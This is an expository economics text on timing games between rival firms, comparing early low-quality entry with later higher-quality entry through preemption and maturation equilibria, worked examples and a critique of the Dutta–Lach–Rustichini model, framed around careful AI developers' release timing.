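# Entering early with a weaker product or late with a better one: timing games and careful AI developers

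## Entering first or entering better: the background

A firm developing a new product has to decide when to stop improving it and start selling it. A rival with the same idea makes the decision harder, because the first to launch has the market alone for a while, but the second can offer a better product. Economists study such decisions with timing games, in which each player's main choice is when to act. The founding models date from the early 1980s, and much of the work since concerns whether rivals launch too early.

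AI companies face the same choice between releasing a weaker model early and a better one late. A careful developer, meaning one that delayed or restricted a particular release or tested it for longer, gives its rushed rivals a head start. Whether it can stay in business alongside them depends on how much a later, better product earns.

Theory can show which market conditions favour the later firm, but only for the profits the theorist assumes. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the profits and can observe whether people wait or rush as the theory predicts. Market records cover real firms, but they don't show what a pioneer would have earned by waiting another year. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, found few explicit links between the empirical studies and the models of strategic rivalry.

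### The value of another year

Suppose first that a firm has no rival. Its product gains one unit of quality for each year of development, and development costs no money. The firm can launch only once, and after the launch it earns $1 million a year for every unit of quality, forever. The discount rate, ρ, is 10% a year, so profit is worth about 10% less for each year it is delayed.

At year five, one more year of work lifts quality from five units to six and raises all later profit by 20%. The delay costs about 10% of the value of the whole profit stream, so the firm should wait. At year twenty, another year of work raises later profit by only 5% and the delay still costs about 10%, so the firm has waited too long. The gain and loss balance at year ten, which is 1/ρ. Valued at the start of development, a launch is worth about $30 million at year five, $37 million at year ten and $27 million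 at year twenty.

Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late Than Early*, describe the same trade-off for a monopolist, whose yearly profits are higher but start later if it spends longer on development. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, point out that the trade-off also arises when the product stays the same but becomes cheaper to launch over time.

Smirnov and Wait illustrate the case of two competing firms with phone makers. The one that launches first may win loyal customers and a network of related products, while the one that waits can offer more features and memory, perhaps at lower cost. With two firms, a year of extra development may also be a year in which the rival has every customer. How much that matters depends on what the two firms earn once both products are on sale.

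### Why different qualities soften price competition

Two products are vertically differentiated when one is of higher quality, so that every buyer would choose it if the prices were equal. Both can still sell if the weaker product is cheaper, because some buyers care less about quality than others.

In a hypothetical market, four million buyers each buy one product a year. The amount they would pay per unit of quality is spread evenly from $1 to $5. Production costs nothing. One firm sells a product of quality 10 and the other a product of quality 12, and each sets the price that earns it the most given the other's price. The weaker product then costs $2 and the better one $6. The better product's two extra units of quality cost $4, or $2 each, so the three million buyers who value a unit above $2 choose it and the other million choose the weaker one. Neither firm gains by changing its price.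 For example, if the firm with the weaker product charged $1 or $3, its profit would fall from $2 million to $1.5 million.

| Qualities on sale | Prices | Weaker firm's yearly profit | Better firm's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | $0 and $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 and 11 | $1 and $3 | $1 million | $9 million |
| 10 and 12 | $2 and $6 | $2 million | $18 million |
| 10 and 14 | $4 and $12 | $4 million | $36 million |

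Both firms earn more as the gap widens, including the one whose product has not changed, because a price cut wins fewer buyers. A $1 cut moves a million buyers from one product to the other when the gap is one unit, but only 250,000 when it is four. Either way, the firm that cut its price collects less from every customer it already had. When the products are identical, the smallest cut takes the whole market, so each firm keeps undercutting the other until the price reaches cost.

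Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, proved a general version of this for buyers who differ in income. In their model, firms decide whether to enter, then choose a quality, then set prices. When two firms enter, the one with the better product always earns more, because it could match its rival's price and take all the customers. Both firms' profits rise as the better product improves. Barigozzi and Ma (2018) call the use of differentiated products to soften price competition a basic principle of industrial organization, the economics of how firms compete.

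Shaked and Sutton's model is of limited use to a firm deciding when to launch, because quality costs nothing up to a fixed ceiling and both firms choose it at the same moment. Their equilibrium therefore has a mirror image in which the firms swap places, and they say that the question of which firm gets the higher quality lies outside the model. If quality takes time, the firm that ends up with the better product must stay out of the market while the other sells alone. That is a large concession in the example above, where a firm alone with a product of quality 10 would charge $25 and earn $62.5 million a year, far more than either firm earns in any row of the table.

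### Leader and follower curves

Two curves describe a timing game between two firms. The leader is whichever firm enters first, and the follower is the other. If the first entry happens at date t, L(t) is the leader's profit over the whole life of the market and F(t) is the follower's. In both cases, the follower chooses its own best entry date once the leader has entered. Profits on both curves are valued as of the same starting date, so their heights can be compared.

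Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, supply a numerical case that is simple enough to follow by hand. Two identical firms can each pay once to enter a market. A firm that is in the market alone earns 440 a year, and when both are in, each earns 300. The cost of entry starts at a prohibitive 20,000 and falls at a rate of 24% a year. The discount rate is again 10%, which makes the discounted cost of entering at year t

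c(t) = 20,000 · e^(−0.34t).

The product itself does not improve in this example, and waiting pays only because entry gets cheaper.

The follower's decision comes first in the reasoning, although it comes last in time. With the leader already in, the follower is in effect a lone firm choosing a date. It enters when the saving from further delay no longer covers the 300 a year it is giving up, which happens at T = 13.0 years. That date does not depend on when the leader entered, as long as the leader was earlier. So

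L(t) = (440/ρ)(e^(−ρt) − e^(−ρT)) + (300/ρ)e^(−ρT) − c(t)

F(t) = (300/ρ)e^(−ρT) − c(T).

The first term of L(t) is the profit from the years alone, and the second is the profit from sharing the market afterwards.

| Year of first entry | Leader's lifetime profit | Follower's lifetime profit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 470 | 577 |
| 10.1 (crossing date, x') | 577 | 577 |
| 11 | 608 | 577 |
| 11.4 (preferred date, xM) | 611 | 577 |
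| 12 | 606 | 577 |
| 13 | 577 | 577 |

The leader's profit peaks at year 11.4, the preferred date, when a firm sure of going first would choose to enter. The curves meet at year 10.1, the crossing date, when leading and following are equally profitable. Before then, each firm would rather be second because entry is still expensive, and between that date and year 13 each would rather be first.

### Firms that commit to a date

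Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied two identical firms that learn of a cost-reducing innovation and must decide when to adopt it. A firm that waits forgoes profit, but the cost of adoption falls over time. In Hoppe's account of the model, both firms fix their adoption dates at the start and keep to them, as if neither would ever learn what the other had done. Adopting raises profit more for the first adopter than for the second. Under these conditions, the firms adopt at different dates, and the earlier one earns more.

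In the numerical case, the leader commits to year 11.4 and earns 611, while the follower commits to year 13.0 and earns 577. The follower would not have gained by committing to an earlier date. If it entered at year 11 and its rival still entered at 11.4, it would have the market alone for less than five months and earn 542.

Reinganum (1981) extended the result to many firms in a companion article, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, and attributed the staggered dates purely to strategic behaviour, since the firms are identical and know exactly what the innovation is worth. Quirmbach (1986), in *The Diffusion of New Technology and the Market for an Innovation*, argued instead that adoption spreads out because later adopters gain less and pay less, and that strategic behaviour is inessential. The numbers here fit Quirmbach's explanation fairly well. The second firm enters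 later because it stands to gain 300 a year, compared with 440 for the first.

### Firms that cannot commit

The commitment strongly affects each firm's profit. Suppose firm A plans to lead by entering at year 11.4, but its rival, B, enters at year 11. A would then earn 545 by keeping to its plan and 577 by waiting until year 13.0, so it would prefer to wait. B can work this out in advance. If A is free to revise its plan, B earns a lifetime profit of 608 by entering early and having the market to itself for two years, compared with 577 if it follows.

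Subgame perfection excludes plans like A's. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no firm can gain by departing from its strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Steg (2018) explains in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* that in a timing game this means reconsidering the firms' plans at every date when no firm has yet moved, so that threats no firm would carry out have no influence.

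Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, applied this requirement to Reinganum's problem, and the leader's advantage disappeared. In the numerical case, suppose A intends to enter at year 11.4 and B to follow. B can enter slightly earlier, at 11.3, and collect almost all of the leader's 611, which leaves A with the follower's 577. A foresees this and plans for 11.2, B then does better with 11.1, and the planned entry date keeps moving earlier. At each step, the firm that moves earlier gives up a little of the leader's profit to avoid being the follower. Leading is still worth 595 at year 10.5, but at year 10.1 it is worth 577, the same as following, so neither firm has an incentive to go earlier. A firm that entered at year 9 would earn 470, less than if it had let its rival go first.

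The undercutting happens in the firms' reasoning and takes no time, so an observer would see only one firm entering at year 10.1 and the other at year 13.0. This is a preemption equilibrium: fear of being beaten to entry brings the first entry forward, here by about 16 months. The race uses up the leader's extra 34 (rent dissipation), leaving both firms with 577 (rent equalization). The leader loses the 34 by entering while entry is still expensive. The discounted cost is about 643 at the crossing date, against 414 at the preferred date, and the longer period alone in the market recovers only about 195 of the difference.

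The leader's curve is still rising at the crossing date, so a firm enters then only if any hesitation would mean being preempted, as Steg (2016) explains in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*. Fudenberg and Tirole had to devise unconventional strategies to express this in continuous time. Steg showed that the same outcome appears when firms can move only on separate dates and the gaps between the dates shrink towards zero. Each firm then leads with probability one half.

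Identical firms that cannot commit do not always race. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can also hold back and adopt together at a late date. This requires that they already earn something that a rival's adoption would reduce, so it cannot happen in the numerical case, where firms earn nothing before entering. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that firms in preemption games also wait longer when each keeps its progress secret than when that information is public.

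A more basic limitation of these adoption models, for anyone interested in careful developers, is that the technology never improves. A firm that waits pays less for it but never ends up with a better product than its rival. Dutta and colleagues made this objection and let quality grow with time. They also noticed that preemption only rules out equilibria in which the leader earns more than the follower, since the follower would then enter first. The leader can still earn less, because a firm that would rather be second cannot make its rival go first. This allows what they call a maturation equilibrium, in which the leader enters at its preferred date and the follower enters later with a better product and earns a higher lifetime profit.

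## The Dutta–Lach–Rustichini model of early weak and late strong entry

In the model of Dutta and colleagues, two firms develop the same newly discovered technology. Quality rises by one unit a year, so x can stand for both a date and the quality available on that date. Each firm decides only when to turn the current technology into a product and start selling it. Development costs nothing, each firm can launch once, and a product keeps the quality it had at launch.

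A firm selling alone earns R(x) a year, where x is the quality of its product, and R(x) rises with x. Once both firms are selling, their yearly profits depend only on the gap θ between their products' qualities. The firm with the better product earns r(θ) and the firm with the weaker one earns r(−θ). Profits are therefore the same when the qualities are 5 and 15 as when they are 50 and 60. The better firm's profit rises with the gap. Dutta and colleagues leave open whether the weaker firm gains or loses from a wider gap, although in their worked example it gains, as it did in the price competition described earlier.

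If both firms try to launch at the same moment, one is chosen at random to succeed, and the other can launch at any later time. One justification for this tie-breaking rule is that a shared resource, such as advertising, can support only one launch at a time.

### The follower's delay

Suppose the leader has just entered. If the follower waits θ years, it will enter with a product θ units better and earn r(θ) a year from then on. Valued at the moment of the leader's entry, that is worth

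e^(−ρθ) · r(θ)/ρ.

Another year of development widens the gap but delays all of the follower's profit. The best delay, θ*, is the one at which further waiting increases profit at the discount rate, ρ. If profit is proportional to the gap, it grows at a rate of 1/θ after a delay of θ years, so θ* = 1/ρ, or ten years at a discount rate of 10%.

The follower waits ten years from the leader's entry, because it earns only from the quality that its rival lacks. The firm without a rival in the earlier example also waited ten years, but from the start of development.

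The follower enters θ* years after the leader, with a product θ* units better, regardless of when the leader enters. If the leader enters a year sooner, the follower therefore does too. In the adoption example, where the technology did not change, the follower entered at year 13.0 however early the leader had moved.

The two profit curves follow directly. Valued at the start of development, they are

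F(x) = e^(−ρ(x + θ*)) · r(θ*)/ρ

L(x) = e^(−ρx) · [(1 − e^(−ρθ*)) · R(x) + e^(−ρθ*) · r(−θ*)]/ρ.

The first term in the square brackets is the leader's profit from its θ* years alone in the market, and the second is its profit after that, as the firm with the weaker product.

F(x) falls steadily, because a later first entry postpones the follower's profit without increasing it. L(x) rises while better quality is worth waiting for, and then falls. Dutta and colleagues assume that it has a single peak, at the preferred date xM. The curves can cross at most once, because discounting affects both equally and only L(x) includes R(x), which rises with time. Following pays more than leading before the crossing date x' and less after it.

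### When the firms race and when they don't

The firms race to enter if the crossing date x' comes before the leader's preferred date xM. If xM comes first, the leader can wait until then without being preempted.

The race works as it did with an unchanging technology. Before x', each firm earns more by waiting. If a firm expects its rival to enter first at some date after x', it does better to enter just before that date. The first entry therefore happens at x', chance decides which firm makes it, and the second firm enters θ* years later. Both firms earn the same in this preemption equilibrium.

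Now suppose that xM comes before x'. Firm A plans to enter at xM, or as soon as possible afterwards if it misses that date, while firm B plans to lead only from x' onwards. A faces no threat before x', so it can enter when the leader's profit peaks. B could enter just before xM, but it would earn more by following than by leading then. Neither firm gains by changing its plan. This is the maturation equilibrium, in which A earns the highest profit available to any leader and B earns more than A.

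Dutta and colleagues reason backwards from x' to show that no other outcome is possible without randomization. Shortly before x', L(x) is falling, so the eventual leader loses if both firms wait. One firm, say A, must therefore be ready to enter at once. B knows this and prefers following to leading, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date back to xM. Before xM, L(x) is still rising, so A waits too.

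In both equilibria, the weaker product comes first and the better one follows θ* years later, so an observer can't tell from this pattern alone whether the firms raced. A race differs in that the first firm enters before xM and both firms earn the same lifetime profits.

The follower earns at least as much as the leader in both equilibria. A firm that plans to enter late can therefore do well even if its rival rushes, provided that the delay gives it a better product that buyers will pay for.

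If the firms are identical, both want to be second in the maturation equilibrium, and the model does not determine whether A or B goes first. The race does not have this weakness. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) sharply contrasts games in which both players want to be second with preemption games for this reason. Dutta and colleagues find that some differences between the firms, such as one already selling an older product, can settle the order.

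If the firms can't settle the order of entry, each may pick a random entry date after xM, hoping the other will go first. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, credit Steg with showing that a second-mover advantage can lead to such a standoff. In this model, the standoff would eliminate the follower's extra profit on average. A firm that randomizes must be just as willing to enter at xM as at any later date it might pick, so its expected profit can't exceed the leader's profit at xM. Whichever firm happens to pick the later date would still get the second-mover advantage.

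### An example with two ranges of buyers

Dutta and colleagues illustrate the two outcomes with buyers whose taste for quality spreads evenly from a to b, where b is more than twice a. A buyer with taste m values a product of quality x at m times x. The firms compete on price as in the earlier example, so when the gap is θ, the weaker product costs (b − 2a)θ/3 and the better one costs (2b − a)θ/3. With one buyer for each unit of taste, yearly profits are

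R(x) = b²x/4 (a firm alone)

r(θ) = (2b − a)²θ/9 (the better product)

r(−θ) = (b − 2a)²θ/9 (the weaker product).

All three are proportional to quality or to the gap, so the follower's delay is 1/ρ. Setting L(x) equal to F(x) gives the crossing date, and setting the slope of L(x) to zero gives the preferred date:

x' = 0.776 · (1 − (a/b)²)/ρ

xM = (1 − 0.259 · (1 − 2a/b)²)/ρ.

The value 0.776 is 4/(3(e − 1)), and 0.259 is a third of it. If a falls while b stays the same, tastes become more diverse, so x' moves later and xM moves earlier. The preferred date moves earlier because more diverse tastes let the weaker firm charge more once its rival has arrived. The leader then gains more from starting the shared market sooner and has less reason to wait for higher quality.

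For a numerical comparison, suppose the keenest buyer will pay up to $4 a year per unit of quality, and there are a million buyers for each dollar of the range. The least keen buyer will pay up to $1 per unit in the narrow market, so a/b is 0.25, and up to 8 cents in the broad market, so a/b is 0.02. The discount rate is 10%.

| | Narrow tastes (a/b = 0.25) | Broad tastes (a/b = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
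| Crossing date, x' | 7.3 years | 7.8 years |
| Preferred date, xM | 9.4 years | 7.6 years |
| First entry | 7.3 years | 7.6 years |
| Second entry | 17.3 years | 17.6 years |
| Leader's lifetime profit | $96.8 million | $118.1 million |
| Follower's lifetime profit | $96.8 million | $119.7 million |
| Outcome | Preemption | Maturation |

The entry dates are almost the same in the two markets, but the leader enters about two years before its preferred date when tastes are narrow and on its preferred date when they are broad. The follower has a small advantage of 1.4% in the broad market.

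Rent dissipation is slight in the narrow market. An exclusive right to go first would be worth $99.2 million, so the race costs the leader only $2.4 million. The two firms' profits equalize mostly because the follower earns more. If the leader could safely wait until year 9.4, the follower would enter at year 19.4 and earn $78.6 million. With the race, the follower enters two years earlier and earns $96.8 million.

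The two firms together therefore earn more when they race, about $194 million compared with $178 million. A leader choosing its own best date ignores how much its delay reduces the follower's profit. In the adoption example with an unchanging technology, the follower's date was fixed, so the race only reduced profit. Here, buyers get both products two years sooner, but each product is about two units worse than without the race.

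### How strong the second-mover advantage is

Because profits in the example are proportional to quality, a short test shows when the follower earns more. Let m be the yearly profit that each unit of quality brings a firm alone in the market, and let d be the yearly profit that each unit of the gap brings the better of two firms. At the leader's preferred date, the ratio of the follower's lifetime profit to the leader's is

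F(xM)/L(xM) = d/(m · (e − 1)).

The follower earns more than the leader only if d > (e − 1)m, or about 1.72m. A unit of advantage over a rival must therefore be worth considerably more than a unit of quality is worth to a monopolist, which is a demanding condition because a monopolist faces no price competition. The factor 1.72 comes from how the two firms divide the time after the first entry. The follower's best delay is 1/ρ years, and the leader has the market alone during those years, which account for 63% of the discounted value of a constant income. All the years after that account for the other 37%.

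In the narrow market, a monopolist earns $4 million a year per unit of quality, and the better of two firms earns $5.4 million a year per unit of the quality gap between them. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 1.36, so the firms race. In the broad market, the better firm earns $7.0 million per unit of the gap, and the ratio is 1.74, just high enough for maturation.

Dutta and colleagues state that the example has a maturation equilibrium when a/b is below a constant that does not depend on the discount rate. The constant is 2 − 1.5√(e − 1), or about 0.034, so the keenest buyer must value quality at least about 30 times as much as the least keen one. The follower's advantage is largest when the least keen buyer places no value on quality. Even then, d is only 1.78 times m, and the follower earns 3.5% more than the leader.

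An advantage of this size is fragile because the calculation assumes that the follower can develop its product for ten more years, without any sales, at no cost. It also assumes that both firms know exactly how fast quality will rise.

### Buyers who can refuse both products

The example also treats buyers inconsistently. A firm alone in the market sells only to those who find its price worth paying, which excludes anyone with a taste below b/2. Once both firms are selling, however, every buyer must buy one of the two products.

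This makes no difference in the narrow market. When the second firm enters, the weaker product has a quality of 7.3 and costs $6.67. The least keen buyer values it at $7.27, so even that buyer is willing to buy it.

The assumption that buyers cannot refuse to buy matters a great deal in the broad market. The weaker product has a quality of 7.6 and costs $12.80, but the least keen buyer values it at only 61 cents. The model assigns the weaker firm every buyer with a taste below $1.36 per unit of quality, and even the keenest of them values the product at $10.36. If buyers could refuse, the weaker firm would sell nothing at $12.80.

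The profits are impossible for the same reason. In the example, the two firms have qualities of 7.6 and 17.6 and together earn $86 million a year. A monopolist selling both products could get at most about $70 million from willing buyers.

Wauthy (1996), in *Quality Choice in Models of Vertical Differentiation*, worked out when two firms with products of different quality serve the whole market. The answer depends on the range of buyers' tastes and the gap in quality. If tastes are similar enough, everyone buys at the prices the firms choose. If tastes vary widely, the firms prefer to leave the least keen buyers unserved. In between, the firm with the weaker product sets its price just low enough to keep the least keen buyer. Wauthy argues that economists should not assume one of these outcomes in advance, because once everyone is buying, the firms compete only for market share.

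When the first firm enters at the race date and the two products are ten years of development apart, all buyers are willing to buy at the example's prices only if the keenest buyer values quality less than about 4.2 times as much as the least keen buyer. But maturation in the example requires a ratio of about 30. Every market in which Dutta and colleagues find a second-mover advantage therefore depends on some buyers making a purchase when they would be better off buying nothing.

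Allowing refusals changes the prices and profits in the broad market considerably, even before the firms adjust their entry dates:

| Qualities 7.6 and 17.6 | Weaker product's price | Better product's price | Weaker firm's yearly profit | Better firm's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every buyer must buy | $12.80 | $26.40 | $16.4 million | $69.7 million |
| Buyers may refuse | $4.85 | $22.42 | $5.4 million | $50.3 million |

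Both firms lose profit, but the better firm's loss matters more for the timing. The weaker firm has to cut its price to keep any customers, and the better firm has to cut its price too, though by less. A quality gap is then worth less to the follower, while the leader's profit from its years as the only seller stays the same.

The new profits also depend on both quality levels, not only on the gap between them, which breaks the assumption that made the follower's delay constant. In this case, Dutta and colleagues expect the follower's best delay to vary with the leader's quality. They allow for several equilibria, but each would still be either a preemption or a maturation equilibrium. *A Theory of Stopping Time Games with Applications to Product Innovations* (Dutta and Rustichini, 1993) provides the more general theory they rely on, which reduces the search for such equilibria to a single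 firm's choice of when to stop.

Smirnov and Wait give a simple rule for the date of first entry. If following is at least as profitable as leading at the start, and the follower's profit never rises as the first entry moves later, the leader enters when the lower of the two profit curves is highest. That date is where the curves cross if they cross before the leader's curve peaks, and otherwise it is the date of the peak.

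Recalculating both curves for the broad market, with buyers free to refuse, puts the crossing date at 7.1 years and the preferred date at 9.6. The firms race to enter first, so the leader enters at year 7.1 and the follower 8.6 years later, and each earns about $91 million. If the leader could wait safely until year 9.6, it would earn $94 million and the follower $74 million. The example's 1.4% advantage for the follower thus becomes a 27% advantage for a leader that can wait safely, and competition for that advantage brings the first entry forward.

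The same holds for every market in which the original example gives maturation, because the least keen buyers no longer affect prices once the firms leave them unserved. The result is less clear when tastes are moderately diverse. If the keenest buyer values quality about six times as much as the least keen, the follower can still come out ahead under the recalculated curves, because the rival follows sooner when the leader enters later. This occurs only in a narrow range of markets, where the original example predicts a race.

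Two later models reach similar results. Smirnov and Wait model a market in which development is free and buyers may refuse to buy, but customers face a cost to switch from the leader to the follower. Firms race until leading and following have equal payoffs. Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube (2001), in *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition*, extended the work of Dutta and colleagues and also found a race with equal payoffs when improving quality is cheap.

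The proof that the two types of equilibrium exist still holds. It needs only a leader's curve with a single peak and a falling follower's curve, and some profit functions will put the peak before the crossing. But the example no longer supports Dutta and colleagues' claim that diverse tastes are one reason why the late firm earns more, because very diverse tastes lead to a race when buying is voluntary.

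The criticism applies to the 1993 working paper. Dutta's *Innovation and Product Differentiation* had already described competition after a discovery as a contest over quality improvements. Dutta and colleagues' 1995 journal article has almost the same abstract as the working paper, including the claims that no monopoly profit is dissipated and that the later innovator earns more. Smirnov and Wait also attribute to the article both types of equilibrium and the assumption that profits depend only on the difference between entry dates. The model and its main result therefore appear to have been published unchanged. Neither the abstract nor Smirnov and Wait's description mentions the example with evenly spread tastes, so it is unclear whether the example changed.

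### Quality that stops at launch

The follower can gain an advantage only because the leader's product stops improving once it goes on sale. This assumption fits goods that are expensive to redesign better than it fits software or AI models, which developers can update after release.

Dutta and colleagues call the assumption the controversial part of their model and partly relax it. They write that a product may keep improving on the market as long as it improves more slowly than it would have in the laboratory. If the leader's product improved as fast after launch as the follower's did in the laboratory, the follower would give up years of sales and still arrive with an identical product. Price competition would then eliminate both firms' profits.

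If products improve after launch but more slowly than in the laboratory, both types of equilibrium remain possible in general, but the example changes a lot. If a product on the market improves at a tenth of the laboratory rate, each year of waiting gives the follower 0.9 units of advantage instead of one. Its best delay is still ten years, but the gap is nine units and its profit is 10% lower than before. The follower's profit advantage was never more than 3.5%, so the firms race however diverse buyers' tastes are. Improvement after launch at about 3.4% of the laboratory rate is enough to remove the last maturation equilibrium even when buyers are forced to buy, and 1.4% is enough in the broad market.

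The assumption that each firm launches only once is harder to relax. In the narrow market, the leader's profit falls from $29 million a year to $4.4 million when the follower arrives. The leader would then have a strong reason to replace its product, and the technology in the laboratory has improved by ten units since its first launch. It would gain nothing by matching the follower's quality, since identical products earn no profit, but it could wait and launch a better product than the follower's.

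Suppose the early firm launched a second product ten years after the late firm's entry, that this product was ten units better than the late firm's, and that neither firm launched again. If the first two entry dates stayed the same, the early firm's lifetime profit would rise from $97 million to $129 million and the late firm's would fall to $64 million. But those dates would change. A late firm that expected to be overtaken might enter at a different time or plan a second product of its own, and the early firm would take that into account before its first launch.

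Dutta and colleagues recognized that repeated innovation is common but left it for later work. They noted that existing models of repeated innovation omitted waiting, because each invention arrives finished and firms adopt it immediately. Dutta and Rustichini had studied one aspect of a model with both waiting and repeated launches, but Dutta and colleagues wrote that the overall process was still poorly understood.

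## How the cost of quality changes who gains from waiting

The models so far treat development as free. When each year of work costs money, the follower pays for longer than the leader, but models that include this cost give opposite results about who gains. In one, expensive development gives the follower the higher profit, while in another the leader earns several times as much as the follower. Most of the difference comes from when the late firm starts work.

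### Costly quality in a single period

Lehmann-Grube (1997), in *Strategic Choice of Quality When Quality is Costly*, showed that the firm with the better product earns the higher profit even when firms have to pay for quality. In the model, two firms choose their qualities and then compete. The cost of a given quality is the same however much the firm sells, and it is convex, meaning that each further unit of quality costs at least as much as the one before. The result holds for every cost of this kind, whether the firms choose their qualities at the same time or one after the other.

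The advantage of having the better product can be large. Suppose four million buyers value a unit of quality at anything from $0 to $4 and can choose not to buy. Developing a product of quality q costs q²/2 million dollars, and two firms choose their qualities simultaneously for a single year of sales. They choose about 4.1 and 0.8. The firm with the better product spends $8.2 million on development and makes a profit of $6.3 million, while the other spends $0.3 million and makes $0.4 million.

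Prusa and Aoki, in *Sequential vs. Simultaneous Choice With Endogenous Quality*, found that when one firm chooses its quality before the other, both invest less in quality than when they choose simultaneously. The firms' combined profit is higher, and buyers are worse off.

In these models one firm chooses first, but both products go on sale together. Neither firm ever has the market to itself, and the better product takes no longer to arrive, so the firm that chooses first has no reason to leave the better product to its rival. Lambertini and Tedeschi (2003), in *Sequential Entry in a Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, object that a one-period model cannot represent the trade-off at all, because a firm that wants high quality has to wait for its research to finish and loses monopoly profits in the meantime.

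### Both firms develop from the start

Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube kept the time that quality takes and added its cost. Their firms start work on the same day, as in the model of Dutta and colleagues, but buyers may refuse both products. In the version that Hoppe sets out, a firm still in development pays λ a year for each unit of quality it has already reached, so improving a good product costs more than improving a poor one. If the leader enters at date x and the follower at date y,

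L(x) = (leader's discounted sales) − λ · ∫₀ˣ s·e^(−ρs) ds

F(x) = (follower's discounted sales) − λ · ∫₀ʸ s·e^(−ρs) ds.

The two firms spend the same amount until date x. After that only the follower spends, and it has reached the expensive part of the work.

The broad market from the previous section, with buyers free to refuse, can show what the cost does:

| Yearly cost per unit of quality reached | First entry | Second entry | Leader's lifetime profit | Follower's lifetime profit | Outcome |
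|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 7.1 years | 15.7 years | $90.9 million | $90.9 million | Preemption |
| $0.5 million | 6.5 years | 13.8 years | $74.2 million | $74.2 million | Preemption |
| $2 million | 4.1 years | 9.1 years | $41.6 million | $55.5 million | Waiting game |
| $8 million | 1.2 years | 3.7 years | $10.8 million | $38.0 million | Waiting game |

The firms race to enter first, and earn the same, when the cost is below about $1 million a year per unit, a quarter of what a monopolist would earn from that unit each year. Above that cost, each firm would rather enter second. Hoppe reports that numerical work by the same two economists also found a single cost at which this changes.

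The follower comes out ahead even though it spends more on development. At a cost of $2 million per unit, its development costs $47 million in discounted terms, compared with $13 million for the leader. But the cost also makes both firms launch sooner than they would if development were free, which hurts the leader and helps the follower. The leader's income from its years alone in the market drops from $81 million to $43 million, because it sells a weaker product for a shorter time. The follower's sales are worth $102 million instead of $91 million, because they begin more than six years earlier.

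For any given entry dates, the cost lowers the F curve more than the L curve, which makes the crossing date earlier, moving it from year 7.1 to year 5.3. The leader's preferred date moves much further, from year 9.6 to year 4.1. When development was free, a leader that could safely wait from year 7.1 to year 9.6 gained only about $3 million by waiting, so a little extra spending makes that wait unprofitable. Once the preferred date comes before the crossing date, nobody gains by preempting the leader.

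At $8 million per unit, the leader is the only seller for just two and a half years. That period accounts for 22% of the discounted value of a constant income starting at the first entry, compared with 58% when development is free. Profits then depend mostly on the long period when both products are on sale, and the better product earns more in that period. Very expensive development therefore makes the timing game similar to Lehmann-Grube's single-period game, with the follower as the high-quality firm.

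In Hoppe's account, the second mover has an advantage if better quality mainly takes effort (spending), but not if it mainly takes time, which gives the early firm a long monopoly.

Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube also found that the second-mover advantage grows steadily as research becomes more expensive. With the cost function above, this can hold only if the advantage is measured as the ratio of the follower's profit to the leader's, which rises from 1.3 to 3.5 between the last two rows of the table. The dollar gap also widens, from $14 million to $27 million, but it must eventually shrink because extreme costs push both profits towards zero. At $32 million per unit, the follower would earn less than $22 million, so the gap would already be smaller than $27 million.

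A second-mover advantage of this kind doesn't necessarily mean the late firm is doing well. The follower's own profit falls from $91 million to $38 million down the table, and only its position relative to the leader improves. It also needs more patient investors. At $2 million per unit, it spends about $84 million (undiscounted) before its first sale, while the leader spends about $17 million. The model doesn't limit borrowing, so the follower never runs out of money before its better product is ready, though a real firm might.

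Identical firms can also end up in the standoff described earlier, since both would rather follow.

### A general method, and cheaper production

*Innovation timing games* (Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube, 2005), a later paper by the same two economists, gives an algorithm for cases that earlier techniques could not handle. Smirnov and Wait restated this algorithm as the rule given earlier for the date of first entry, in which the leader enters when the lower of the two profit curves is highest.

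The method does not require a formula for the equilibrium, which helps here because the follower's best delay depends on the leader's quality in a complicated way. The leader's curve may also have several peaks. According to Smirnov and Wait, Fudenberg and Tirole's framework allowed this only if every peak after the first coincided with the follower's curve.

The method requires that the follower's profit never rises as the first entry moves later. Smirnov and Wait show how it can fail otherwise, using an example with two owners of an asset whose price is climbing. The profits from selling first and selling second both rise with time, so the method gives the last possible date as the answer. But on that date selling first pays more than selling second, so each owner would try to sell a little sooner. The game has three equilibria, all before that date.

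Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube applied the algorithm to two types of innovation. For product innovation, where waiting improves the product, they again found a waiting game only when research is expensive. For process innovation, where waiting lowers the cost of production, they found one however much research costs. In both cases, the second-mover advantage grows with the cost of research.

The result for process innovation probably depends on how the firms divide the customers. Smirnov and Wait modified the example so that customers become attached to the first seller. Price is fixed, research is free, and production gets cheaper the later a firm enters. After the second firm enters, the leader keeps at least half the market, and it keeps more the longer it was alone. In this version the firms race to enter first and earn the same. The late firm still produces more cheaply, but it can't use its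 lower costs to win the leader's customers.

### The follower starts after the first launch

Lambertini and Tedeschi reach a much less favourable result for the late firm. In their model, one firm has invented a new product that nobody else knows is possible, so the inventor is certain to launch first. The other firm learns of the idea at the launch and can only then begin development. It gets no help from the inventor's work, so it needs as much time and money to reach a given quality as the inventor would have needed. Development costs c per unit of time, however good the product already is.

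The leader can sell a weak product early, or develop for longer and sell a strong one. The follower then chooses whether to come in above the leader's quality or below it. Lambertini and Tedeschi show that the outcome depends on a single number,

k = ρc/b²,

where b is the keenest buyer's taste for quality. A high k means that firms are impatient, that development is expensive or that buyers care little about quality.

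They report three ranges of k. When k is below about 0.0203, the leader enters with the better product and the follower with a weaker one. From there up to nearly 0.0625, the leader enters weak and the follower enters strong. In a narrow band just below 0.0625, there is no equilibrium without randomization, because the follower would gain by entering below the leader's already low quality. In the broad market, with a discount rate of 10%, k values of about 0.0203 and 0.0625 correspond to development costs of about $3.2 million and $10 million a year.

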